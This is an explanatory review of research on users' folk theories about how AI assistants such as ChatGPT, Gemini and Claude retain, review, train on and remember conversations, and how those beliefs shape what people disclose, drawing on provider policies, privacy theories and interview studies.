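# How people think AI assistants watch, remember and judge them, and how this changes what they disclose

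## What a folk theory is, and what assistants do with a conversation

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reply to messages that people type or speak. A large language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text, produces the replies. The model usually runs on the computers of a company, called the provider, which also keeps the records of conversations. People use these assistants for spreadsheet formulas and holiday plans, but also to talk about symptoms, debts and quarrels at home. They have some idea of who else might read their messages, how long the messages will be kept, and whether the assistant thinks less of them. Few people get these ideas from the provider's documents, which hardly anyone reads.

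A folk theory is an informal, often untested belief that a person uses to explain how a system works and to decide how to act toward it. For example, someone who sees an advertisement for tents after talking about tents may conclude that their phone listens to them. A mental model, a term from cognitive psychology, is a working picture of a system that a person can simulate in their head to predict what a given action will do. The boundary between the two is loose, and many writers ignore it. Roughly, a mental model has connected parts, while a folk theory can be a single causal claim, and one person can hold folk theories that contradict each other.

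Research on folk theories of algorithms developed around social media feeds. In 2015 Motahhare Eslami and colleagues published interviews with 40 Facebook users, more than half of whom did not know that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. Some had assumed that friends were hiding the missing posts from them. Two years later Michael DeVito and colleagues studied Twitter users' protests against a rumoured algorithmic timeline and connected this resistance to the users' folk theories of what the algorithm would do. A false theory matters as much as a true one, because someone who wrongly believes that a friend is hiding posts from them may become less friendly toward that friend.

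*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups with laypeople. Participants built their theories of chatbots by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use, and comparing chatbots with familiar objects. These theories then shaped their strategies for using the chatbots. A person who hears "machine learning" might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the main assistants learn from each message as it arrives, and so hold back a business idea for fear that the next user will hear it. People can also make the opposite mistake. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) argues that both mistakes come from the same opacity, with people saying too much when the interface feels safe and too little when they start to have doubts.

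### Two readings of the providers' documents

Outsiders cannot inspect providers' systems, so most of what they know about how providers handle conversations comes from what providers publish. Two studies have compared these documents closely.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, a 2025 Stanford University study by King, Klyman and colleagues, examined the privacy documents of six US developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each developer, the researchers started with the main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents shown to users during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings. This gave 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. The team based its coding scheme on California's consumer privacy law and parts of the European data protection regulation, and added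 some categories of its own for language models. They coded the documents by hand, and a second team member checked each coder's work. In nearly every case, the subsidiary documents described practices that the main policy left out.

Christakis, a professor of law at Université Grenoble Alpes, compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek between 1 and 23 February 2026, using help pages, settings screens and interface warnings as well as the formal policies. Both studies record what providers permit themselves to do. Neither is an audit of what providers do in practice, which can be less than they permit themselves and could in principle be more.

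### From the open conversation to the provider's records

Suppose a user of ChatGPT's free plan writes that they have started taking an antidepressant and have not told their partner. Several separate things can then happen to that sentence, and preventing one usually does not prevent the others.

The first is the reply. The model computes it from the conversation so far and any text the provider adds, such as the user's standing instructions. Reading the sentence doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, so a stranger who writes a minute later gets a model that holds no record of the antidepressant. If the fact comes up again next week, the provider has stored it and supplied it to the model again.

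Saved memory is designed to do this. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of 29 October 2026, the system can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. A saved memory is a note that the user asks for or that the system creates unprompted. OpenAI stores it apart from the chat it came from, so deleting one can leave the other in place. Someone who wants the antidepressant forgotten has to delete both, along with any file or connected source that mentions it. The option "Don't mention this again" reduces future references but does not delete the source information. Users can open a summary of what the system remembers, but OpenAI warns that it may omit details, so the system may still have a record of the antidepressant even if the summary doesn't mention it.

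Providers also keep the conversations themselves in logs on their servers. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* with its accompanying answers. The entry on reviewed chats in ChatGPT is Christakis's finding of February 2026.

| | ChatGPT (June 2026) | Gemini (May 2026) | Claude (July 2026) |
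|---|---|---|---|
| Saved chat | Until the user deletes it | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Up to 5 years, de-identified, in training pipelines if the user allows training |
| Deleted chat | Up to 30 days more; longer for security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already de-identified it | Leaves the user's activity, but copies that reviewers have read remain | Up to 30 days more in back-end storage |
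| Chat that people review or software flags | No distinct period clearly disclosed | Up to 3 years after review | Up to 2 years if flagged as a violation; the classification scores up to 7 years |

The copies Google keeps for three years remain after a user deletes the conversation because Google has disconnected them from the user's account. This protects the user's identity, but it also means the user can't access or delete the copies. Temporary chats are kept for less time. OpenAI may keep one for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps one for 72 hours.

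In 2025, the exception for legal reasons applied to a great many people. A court ordered OpenAI to preserve records during its litigation with The New York Times, and VentureBeat reported that the company had confirmed keeping temporary chats and chats that users had deleted. Users who had believed their deleted chats were gone were angry. OpenAI told consumers that the order left their training settings unchanged, which was correct but did not address retention, a separate matter from training.

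Human review is separate too. OpenAI's consumer data page, in the version of 2 December 2026, lists four reasons authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support or troubleshooting, to handle legal matters, and to improve models. Opting out of training removes only the last. Similarly, turning off Google's Keep Activity setting stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve its services, unless the user sends feedback, but Google still uses reviewers to protect itself, its users and the public.

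Christakis found that all five services reserve the right to have people read conversations, and that users typically cannot find out whether anyone has selected a particular conversation for review. In February 2026 he credited only Gemini with explicitly warning users about reviewers. On its December help page, OpenAI now similarly asks users to leave out sensitive information they would not want reviewed, but this request does not appear beside the box where people type. Removing the account name may not make a conversation anonymous, because a long personal story can identify the person who told it. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely had access to identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

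### Training use

Training changes the model's parameters. Developers train models in periodic runs on data they have prepared beforehand, so the sentence about the antidepressant could affect only a later model, as one of an enormous number of examples.

King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appear to train on consumer chats by default. The finding is well known and mostly sound, but the six cases are less alike than it suggests. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training. The team relied on a notice in the chat window of Nova, Amazon's chatbot, which said the company may review and retain interactions to improve its services, "including AI models", and their own table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". In May 2025, Anthropic still trained only on the chats of users who had opted in. It announced a switch to training by default that August, and the team updated its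 entry before publication. Developers also tend to write that they "may" use chats, which King and colleagues read as "do" unless the company has ruled it out. That is the prudent reading for a person deciding what to type, but it does not show what share of conversations is actually used for training.

Christakis reached the same general conclusion nine months later for his five services, though his evidence for DeepSeek was weaker. Its policy allowed training and mentioned a right to opt out, but he could not find a clear description of the default or of the opt-out setting. Providers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the organisation opts in.

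For the three providers in the table above, the position on personal accounts is as follows.

- OpenAI has training on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* as of 4 November 2026. Users can turn it off and keep their chat history.
- Google, as of 5 May 2026, uses saved activity to train its models while Keep Activity is on. Turning the setting off also stops future chats from appearing in the user's activity, so that a person who wants ordinary history has to accept training use with it.
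- Anthropic made existing users choose. Anthropic (2025) gave them until 8 October of that year to accept new terms, after which they had to make a selection to go on using Claude. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded the change from outside the company, and Christakis confirmed in February 2026 that the switch is on unless the user turns it off.

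The opt-out at every one of these companies has exceptions, and the oddest involves the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (August 2026 version), if a user who has opted out rates a single reply, the entire conversation may be used for training. Christakis found the same rule at xAI, the developer of Grok. Google's terms are similar in that a user who submits feedback with Keep Activity off also shares the last 24 hours of chats, which are used to improve Google's services. Anthropic keeps the data associated with feedback for five years.

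Opting out also doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review, which Anthropic may use to train the models of its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules. Nor does opting out remove data from training that has already started or from models the company has already trained, according to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*

Christakis notes that no provider strictly guarantees that a model trained on consumer chats won't repeat a user's secret to a stranger. He cites an experiment from early 2026 in which researchers from Stanford and Yale got Gemini 2.5 to reproduce 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. But the researchers already had the book, so they could give the model a known opening and ask it to continue, often over many attempts. A stranger looking for one person's confession has no opening to give it. Christakis adds that there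 appear to be few publicly documented cases of chatbots giving out identifiable private chats. On this evidence, the risk is real but small, and for most people smaller than the risk that a reviewer reads the conversation.

On 23 February 2026, Christakis asked all five services whether unpublished ideas could leak to other users. Every answer began with an assurance that the risk was very low or negligible, followed by recommended precautions such as opting out or disguising the details. He does not treat the answers as evidence of what providers do, because language models produce false statements about their own data handling, as they do about other things. Such answers may well be a source of folk theories, since Li and colleagues found that people build these theories partly from using chatbots directly.

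### Advertising and release to outsiders

A company can use a conversation to choose an advertisement without giving the conversation to the advertiser, though the two are easy to confuse. OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, as of 23 October 2026, they are limited to adults on the Free and Go plans. The choice of advertisement can depend on the current chat and, if personalisation is on, on past chats and memory. Advertisers receive total views and clicks, but no chats, names or memories. OpenAI also rules out advertisements near conversations about personal health, which should cover the antidepressant.

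Sources differ on whether users have to agree to personalisation first. Christakis found it on by default in the American test in February, while Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (August 2026) describes a choice that OpenAI offers before personalised advertisements begin. Region or date may explain the difference. Google said in May 2026 that it was not using Gemini chats to show advertisements. Meta goes furthest of the companies covered in Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (August 2026). It can use conversations with its assistant to personalise content and advertising across its services, with exceptions for topics such as health, politics and religion.

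A conversation can still reach people outside the provider after a user turns off training and personalised advertising. Contractors process data on the provider's behalf, under confidentiality obligations. Courts can demand records, and providers can refer some conversations to the police. Users can also share data themselves. When they type into an app that someone else has built with Gemini's Canvas feature, the app's creator receives that data and can store it elsewhere. King and colleagues describe how OpenAI let search engines index chats that users had shared by link, until a public backlash led the company to remove the feature. They found that Amazon's Nova was also posting shared chats for search engines to index, with the user's name removed.

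## Why a belief about the listener could change what people say

Most people who use an assistant know little about logs, reviewers and training runs, but they still have to decide what to tell it. A woman who owes £9,000 on credit cards and has hidden this from her husband might ask an assistant which card to pay off first. The advice would be better if she gave the interest rates, her income and the fact that most of the money went on online gambling. She may hesitate to mention the gambling because she fears that the assistant might think badly of her, or that a reviewer, a lender or a divorce court could one day read what she wrote.

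These worries concern different listeners. Privacy researchers call privacy from other individuals "horizontal" and privacy from companies and governments "vertical". The two are fairly easy to tell apart on a social network, where friends read a post and the company stores it. In *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?*, Chiu and Foote (2026) applied the distinction to companion apps such as Replika, where the conversation partner is the company's product, so the company receives whatever the user tells the partner. One of the 15 users they interviewed found it easier to confide in Replika because "she's just a bot, so she's not going to judge you". But participants also took steps to keep personal information from the companies.

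So the woman with the debt may leave out her name and her bank even if she trusts the assistant completely, and someone who never thinks about the provider may still be too ashamed to type the word "gambling".

This could partly explain a gap that privacy surveys often find between what people worry about and what they do. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82 per cent rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average they doubted that the conversations would stay private. Yet 47.0 per cent had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35.3 per cent their personal finances. People who trust the assistant and distrust the company might well answer this way. But "personal finances" also covers harmless questions, such as one about pensions, and these may account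 for some of the gap.

Which listener a person has in mind also matters. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, Sundar and Nass (2000) gave participants identical interactions with computers, but told some that they were dealing with the computer and others with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, as did the groups in a second study that replaced the programmer with another unseen person. Sundar and Nass concluded that people ordinarily respond to the computer itself as the source. If this holds for assistants, users will seldom think of the provider's staff until a warning or a news story reminds them.

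### Whether a machine can think less of someone

According to mind perception theory, people perceive other minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to think, plan and act) and experience (the capacity to sense and feel). *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) uses the theory to explain why support from an AI might feel safer than support from a person. People expect a human listener to have feelings about what is said, and social reasons to form an opinion of the speaker and perhaps act on it. They credit AI with much less capacity for experience, so they are less likely to suspect it of such motives. An assessment with no motive behind it matters little to them, so they fear negative evaluation less.

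Raveendhran and Foulk extend the argument to well-being after a minor upset and test this in experiments. The idea that less fear leads to more disclosure fits earlier work they cite, in which people were more willing to tell sensitive things to a virtual interviewer than to a real one.

They also acknowledge that their studies can't separate the belief that AI is unable to feel from the belief that it has no wish to judge. The difference could matter a good deal, because mind perception is a much better explanation for why people wouldn't fear an AI's contempt than for why they wouldn't fear the consequences of being judged. A credit-scoring program feels nothing, but people applying for a mortgage have every reason to care how it scores them. Similarly, someone who thinks an assistant is scoring them for its provider may hold back even if they are certain that it has no feelings.

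People may also see little point in confiding in a listener who cannot care. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) report an experiment on chatbots that claim to remember or forget. They found that beliefs about the chatbot's emotional capacity helped some people to open up and discouraged others.

The idea that people tell machines more is much older than chatbots. *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms* (Weisband and Kiesler, 1996) combined 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994 that compared computer questionnaires with interviews or paper forms. People disclosed more on the computer, by 0.33 standard deviations on average, or 0.21 without six outlying studies. The difference was 0.62 when the comparison was a face-to-face interview but only 0.20 when it was a paper form.

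Most of the difference, then, seems to come from removing the interviewer, as we would expect from mind perception. But a paper form can't think badly of anyone either, so the remaining 0.20 needs another explanation. Weisband and Kiesler list several that researchers had offered, including two folk theories about where the information goes, an illusion of privacy and an impression that answers "disappear" into the computer. The effect was also larger in the studies from 1969 to 1982 (0.63) than in those from 1992 to 1994, though it did not fall steadily in between. Weisband and Kiesler had suspected that growing familiarity with computers was responsible, but they found little support for this when they compared students with other adults.

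*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (Cox, 2025) describes the machine heuristic, a related belief that machines are more secure and trustworthy than people. Someone who believes this may confide in an assistant because they think it won't gossip, whatever they think about its feelings.

### Social rules applied to machines

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford, argued that people treat computers much as they treat other people. Researchers using this approach, called "computers as social actors", usually took an established finding about how people treat each other and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed a series of these experiments and concluded that people mindlessly apply social rules, including gender stereotypes, to computers. People can do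 this without believing that the computer is a person, so the woman with the debt can feel embarrassed even if she knows that no one is there.

Whatever makes a human listener seem safer or more judgmental should have the same effect when a machine does it, so people won't necessarily tell machines less. Moon (2000) found in *Intimate Exchanges* that reciprocity and sequence, two familiar influences on conversation between people, also affected whether people revealed intimate information to a computer. People might therefore disclose more to an assistant that "confides" first, and less to one with a face and a disapproving tone. Cox notes conflicting findings on social presence, the sense of being with someone.

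Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), challenged the claim that people react to computers as they do to people. They had 130 students discuss by text which salvaged items would matter most after a plane crash in the desert. Every student received scripted replies from a computer, but some believed they were talking to a program and others to a student in another room. Those who thought their partner was human wrote more per comment (34.9 words versus 27.9). They also made over four times as many remarks relevant to the relationship, such as compliments, questions to the partner and hostile comments (11.9 versus 2.8).

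The script was the same for both groups, so the belief made the difference. People did make some friendly remarks to the supposed program, which leaves room for a weaker version of Reeves and Nass's claim. The experiment also complicates the idea that people are more open with machines, because the coders counted self-disclosures such as "I'm a vegetarian" as friendly remarks. But a person might share more of this small talk with a human and still admit to gambling only to a machine.

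### Growing closer, or never meeting again

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, describes how people move from superficial to intimate disclosure as trust grows between them. On this view, people confide in an assistant as they would in a new friend, starting with small things. They should tell it more over time if it remembers what they said before, because each conversation builds on the last.

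But people also tell strangers on trains things they have never told their friends. Cox and colleagues explain that an encounter that will soon end carries little social risk. For assistants, the two ideas conflict over saved memory, which should help a friendship grow but make a stranger riskier to confide in. Cox and colleagues compared a chatbot that introduced itself as a companion who would remember with one that introduced itself as a stranger who would not.

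The stranger on the train is safe to confide in because he will forget what he hears and doesn't know the speaker's family. These two protections usually go together, but an assistant with saved memory remembers what it is told while remaining outside the user's social circle. Chiu and Foote found that both the perfect memory of companion apps and their separation from real-world networks encouraged people to share. If separation matters most, memory should do little to reduce disclosure until the user connects the assistant to a shared calendar or a family computer.

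Even if a chatbot doesn't remember a conversation, the institution running it may keep a record. Cox and colleagues logged every message that participants sent to the "stranger", for debugging and to count words, though they did not inspect what people had written. OpenAI can also keep copies of temporary chats.

### Benefits, risks and the expectations of a setting

Privacy calculus is the idea that people disclose something when the benefit they expect outweighs the risk. In its simplest form, a person discloses if *b* > *p* × *h*, where *b* is the value of the better answer, *p* is the added chance of harm and *h* is how bad the harm would be. Suppose the woman thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that her message will reach her husband, and she would pay £20,000 to prevent that. The expected cost is £20, and good advice on a £9,000 debt is probably worth more. A folk theory mainly affects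 *p*. If she wrongly believes that the assistant repeats secrets to other users, she will overestimate *p*, disclose less and get worse advice.

People who worry a great deal may still disclose if they think companies already know everything about them, because leaving out one more fact would gain them little. To an observer, this resignation looks just like not caring.

Tran and colleagues also asked whether people would give a chatbot access to their search history, email or device in return for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. On average they would not. Perhaps $200 was too little, or perhaps they did not see the information as something to trade. Privacy calculus can explain any refusal if we assume a large enough *h*, so it makes a prediction only if researchers measure the benefits and risks people perceive before they see what people do.

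Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argued that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting. Researchers usually describe a flow by five features: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the transmission principle, or the condition for passing it on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary. With a debt adviser, it would generally be appropriate to discuss one's salary but not one's physical condition. Nissenbaum (2007) cites the confidentiality rules of law and medicine as examples of such norms.

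Contextual integrity is hard to apply to assistants because people have no settled idea of which setting they are in. The same assistant serves as debt adviser, doctor, diary and search engine. A user who thinks of it as an adviser may expect confidentiality that the provider has never promised. The theory also addresses only when a flow of information is appropriate, so using it to predict behaviour requires assuming that people hold back when they expect a breach.

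In the same survey, Tran and colleagues showed each person 30 short scenarios in which someone received their ChatGPT conversations, and varied seven details at random. Consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying information changed how appropriate people found the sharing. Neither its purpose nor whether the recipient was a hospital or a technology company made a detectable difference. The researchers read this as evidence that the transmission principle matters. But under the theory the recipient should matter too, so the results are somewhat at odds with it. The researchers suggest that people may object to any sharing of their chats, or may draw distinctions that the scenarios did not capture.

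### When feeling watched is enough

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back from lawful speech or activity because someone may be watching. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues trace what is probably the first use of the term in this sense to a 1975 paper by Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo, who argued that surveillance singles people out. In threatening surroundings people would rather be anonymous, they argued, so they censor themselves to become less conspicuous.

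In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), Penney argues that people who feel watched mainly conform to what they take to be the social norm, so they may keep talking, but more respectably. Legal scholars have mostly explained chilling by fear of punishment or of harm to one's privacy, which Penney considers too narrow. Kaminski and Witnov, in *The Conforming Effect* (2015), add that people can conform without noticing. The woman with the debt might ask about "overspending", never mention gambling, and get advice for the wrong problem. A study that counted only abandoned questions would miss this change in what she said.

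*The Chilling Effects of Digital Dataveillance* (Büchi, Festic and Latzer, 2022) sets out the most explicit causal model. Dataveillance is the automated, continuous collection and analysis of the traces people leave in digital systems. In this model, when something draws people's attention to dataveillance, they think communicating online is more likely to have bad consequences for them. They then view communicating online less favourably and intend to do less of it. Each step depends on the person's sense of being watched, which may be mistaken.

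Büchi and colleagues also suggest that open communication recovers only partly after each scandal, so the losses add up. This is still a hypothesis, and Daoust Braun and colleagues (2026) note that the effects researchers have measured tend to be small.

Büchi and colleagues expect stronger chilling when people attribute the watching to human or human-like actors. Mind perception gives a different reason to expect a similar result, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Someone who says less to a person than to an AI may fear the person's contempt, or may fear that the person will tell others. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary participants' beliefs about the listener while keeping their beliefs about the records fixed, and then do the reverse.

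| Account | Listener it mainly concerns | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception | The assistant | Given identical replies, people admit more embarrassing things if they believe the listener cannot feel |
| Computers as social actors | The assistant | Cues that make a person seem judgmental or open have the same effect when a machine gives them |
| Social penetration | The assistant | People disclose more over repeated conversations with an assistant that remembers |
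| Stranger on the train | The assistant | People disclose more when they believe the assistant will forget |
| Privacy calculus | Both | At the same perceived risk, people disclose more when they expect a more useful answer |
| Contextual integrity | The provider and outsiders | People hold back when they expect a recipient or use that does not fit the setting, even if the information is not very sensitive |
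| Chilling effects | The provider and outsiders | A reminder of monitoring makes people drop or tone down lawful questions, even if the actual monitoring has not changed |

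## Interviews on how assistants observe and remember

Before ChatGPT, many people talked to Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant, whose microphones stay on to detect a spoken "wake word". Many people also believed that phones listen to private conversations to choose advertisements. In 2018 Elleen Pan and colleagues examined more than 17,000 Android apps and found no evidence that any secretly recorded sound and sent it away. Advertisers hardly need the sound, because they can make uncanny guesses from browsing, location and purchases. The theory is false as far as anyone has shown, but people were right to suspect that someone could hear them. In 2019 reporters revealed that Amazon, Google and Apple had contractors listening to samples of what people said to their assistants, including recordings started by accident. In 2018 Josephine Lau and colleagues published interviews with 17 smart speaker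 owners and 17 non-owners, and found that the owners understood little of the privacy risks and relied on their trust in the companies.

People who type to an assistant know that their words are sent somewhere. Interviewers have mostly asked them what they think happens to those words next, and whether they expect the assistant to mention them again.

### Four ideas of what memory is

For *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, using ChatGPT's memory feature as the main example. The participants were aged 19 to 27, and most had a university education. They described memory in three ways, and many admitted they did not know how it worked.

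Some interviewees thought of memory as a buffer that empties when the conversation window closes. When the assistant got stuck on a bad instruction, they opened a new chat to "reset" it. This belief once described ChatGPT almost completely. OpenAI announced the memory feature in February 2024, according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), and a post on the company's forum, *ChatGPT can now reference all past conversations* (2025), dates the extension to all past conversations to 10 April 2025. The belief is now true only for people who have turned memory off.

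Starting a new chat works well enough for its usual purpose of escaping earlier instructions. One participant found that the assistant kept revising code to fit their first request, and solved this by starting "a completely new environment". But a new chat does not clear saved memory, so it doesn't help someone who wants the system to forget a diagnosis. OpenAI offers a temporary chat that keeps existing memories out of the conversation when personalisation is off, but the user has to choose it before the conversation starts.

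Zhang and colleagues suspect that the buffer belief gives people a false sense of security and so leads them to disclose more. This is plausible, but the two people they quote as holding the belief don't fit this explanation. One filtered out important personal data before typing, and the other worried about leaks of unpublished work. Both may have distinguished between what the assistant could remember and what the company could keep.

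Another group thought that memory was a kind of training. One participant wondered whether the company took past chats, relabelled them and put them back into the model. ChatGPT does not recall a user's job or diet this way, because saved memory is separate from the model. But the idea is partly true of what can happen to a chat, since OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information for training if the user leaves the model-improvement setting on.

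This belief made people worry that whatever they typed would become a permanent part of a public model. One person was concerned about proprietary source code, and another about having data "used for training from the very beginning". The belief could also lead someone to turn off memory in order to stop training, which would leave training on.

A third group, often people with some technical background, described memory as active processing. One said the system adds the earlier dialogue to each new question, which is very close to how a single conversation works. Another imagined it picking out points worth keeping and putting them in a separate "memory", which is roughly how ChatGPT creates saved memories. These beliefs are mostly true but incomplete, because the system also draws on sources other than saved notes.

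Knowing more did not make these participants more relaxed. One wanted no memory and left identifying details out of prompts, fearing that someone could work out who they were by combining their school and student number. Another doubted that deleting a memory would remove it from the company's database. That doubt is partly justified, because OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days.

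Some frequent and technically trained users also said they did not understand memory. One participant who did AI research had never used the feature, and another was unsure that it existed. One had switched memory on but never opened the page for managing it. People who said they did not understand memory still withheld political views and bank card numbers, much as better-informed participants did. Zhang and colleagues directly tie only the habit of starting new chats to a particular belief, and the other links between belief and behaviour rest on what one or two people said. On this evidence, people's caution seems to depend more on the type of information than on how they think memory works.

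*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two opposite errors, believing that a chatbot learns from a person's chats and remembers them, and believing that it remembers nothing. Both appear among these 18 people. The paper recommends asking where information is stored, who can reuse it and under what policy, instead of whether "the model" remembers. These questions are useful for the participant who worried about the source code, because the answers differ for the conversation, the saved notes and the training data.

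### Surprise at what the system has kept

For *AI Never Forgets*, Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ChatGPT users from varied backgrounds. The participants thought that ChatGPT's memory, unlike a person's, was permanent, detailed, accurate and unemotional. Most were then unpleasantly surprised to learn what it remembered about them. People can apparently believe that a machine never forgets without expecting it to remember particular details of their own lives.

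The beliefs that ChatGPT never forgets and that its memory is detailed and accurate are only partly true. OpenAI says that memory does not retain every detail of every conversation and can change over time, although full chats stay in the user's history until the user deletes them. Participants in the Chinese interviews complained of errors, including one whose old questions about combustion came up in unrelated coursework. The belief about emotions is true of the stored memory, which is text and other data, whether or not it is true of the model.

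Some of the unease is about facts that people never meant to disclose. One of Zhang's participants was certain that the system could infer his profession from his questions, and another compared having things inferred about them to "running naked". The fear that a system draws and stores conclusions about its users is largely justified. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memories stored in ChatGPT, gives the example of an entry recording that a user relies heavily on ChatGPT's advice because they have little money and limited access to doctors. A user might be startled to find such an entry, whether it closely paraphrases what they wrote or goes well beyond it. Because either is possible, the study compares stored memories with users' own words.

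OpenAI told Axios in February 2024 that it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health information, unless users explicitly asked it to. OpenAI now says in its guidance that ChatGPT's memory can include sensitive information that users share. A person who remembers the older assurance could therefore be wrong about what ChatGPT stores today.

One of Zhang's participants complained that ChatGPT showed when it had updated a memory but never which memory it had used. ChatGPT can now list sources beneath a reply, though OpenAI warns that the list may omit some of what shaped the answer.

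### Where people think a message goes

People may know what an assistant can recall but have little idea who receives their messages. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this with 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, whose jobs ranged from writing to construction. Each participant used both Gemini and ChatGPT to look for a hotel in New York, with a shared laboratory account and invented personal details. Gemini searched through Google Hotels, another Google service, while ChatGPT used a plug-in from the travel company Expedia. The researchers stopped participants just before the booking, showed them a picture of a successful confirmation, and asked them to draw where the information had gone.

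| Model | Path of the information | Gemini | ChatGPT | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | User to chatbot to parent company, with the chatbot in charge | 4 | 0 | Partly: Google does receive the data, but Gemini is not a separate holder with its own rules |
| Medium | User to chatbot to parent company to booking service | 4 | 0 | Partly: the company is in the right place, but other holders are missing |
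| Representation | User to parent company, which is the same thing as the chatbot, and then to any booking service | 4 | 0 | Partly: telling Gemini is telling Google, but other holders are missing |
| Agent | User to chatbot to booking service | 9 | 21 | Partly: the booking service does receive data, but the company that runs the chatbot is missing |

The numbers are counts of participants, and each person is counted once for each chatbot. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate because several organisations may hold data at different stages.

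All 21 participants had a mental model of ChatGPT that left out OpenAI. This fits Sundar and Nass's finding that people usually respond to the machine and not to the people behind it. Someone who doesn't think of OpenAI as receiving their message has little reason to look up how long OpenAI keeps it. The task may have exaggerated the omission, because participants noticed Expedia's logo on the screen. They might have drawn something different for a question about a rash, which involves no travel company.

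The diagrams alone did not determine what people would share. Two participants regarded Gemini and Google as one entity. One refused to give payment details because of Google's privacy record, and the other was fairly comfortable because she already knew the company. One man who saw the chatbot as the key player trusted Google's rules more than Gemini's and guessed that Google kept his details in a safer database.

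Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had them about ChatGPT. Sixteen worried about Gemini alone and one about ChatGPT alone. The same people used both systems, so the choice of participants is unlikely to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues connect it to participants' mental models, saying that Expedia's presence made it easier to follow how ChatGPT worked, while everything in Gemini seemed to disappear into Google.

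In the study's own table, nine people held the agent model for both systems, yet eight of them worried about Gemini and three about ChatGPT, so something besides that model must have affected how much they worried. One possible factor is Google's reputation. Another is the task, because Gemini appeared to complete the booking inside the chat, whereas ChatGPT passed the user to Expedia through a link. Six participants thought a privacy notice was unnecessary in ChatGPT because it had not asked them for anything sensitive.

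### How people build their theories

Li and colleagues' focus groups covered more than privacy, and laypeople's theories fell into three areas: where chatbots get their knowledge and how they work, what characteristics they have, and what users can expect from them. People with beliefs about a chatbot's memory are therefore likely to have other beliefs about chatbots too. For example, someone who thinks a chatbot gets its knowledge by collecting everything people type may use that to explain how it knows their name.

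The other interviews suggest how theories built from technical terms, from use and from comparisons can each go wrong. Some of Zhang's participants had picked up the word "training", which refers to a real process, and used it to explain memory, which works differently. People who build a theory from their own use can see what the system does but not why. When a new chat stops repeating an old mistake, this seems to confirm that the system has forgotten everything, but it may have lost only the instruction that caused the mistake.

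Comparing chatbot data to cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser, can mislead people in a less obvious way. Several of Wang's participants wanted to manage chatbot data the way they manage cookies. One said that he knew what happened when he enabled cookies, whereas Gemini was a "black box". People can delete a cookie from their own device, but when they delete a chat, they are asking a company to remove it from its computers and have no way to check that it did.

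In focus groups, people hear each other's explanations and can question and improve them aloud. This helps researchers study how theories form, but makes it harder to know which theories participants held when they arrived.

### What a small sample can and cannot show

Interviews with 18 to 21 people are good for identifying beliefs that users hold. If one user in ten held a certain belief, a random group of 18 would include at least one such person about 85 per cent of the time. For a belief held by one in 20, the chance is about 60 per cent. So a few dozen interviews will probably reveal most of the common beliefs, if the participants are reasonably varied and the interviewer asks about the right things.

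Interviews are a poor way to measure how common a view is. Four of Wang's 21 participants, or 19 per cent, saw Gemini as a medium. Even if those 21 had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 42 per cent. The sample was not random, because people chose to answer an advertisement or join a research panel. Zhang's participants were also young, educated and subject to Chinese regulation, and the researchers suggest that people in Western countries may be more cautious.

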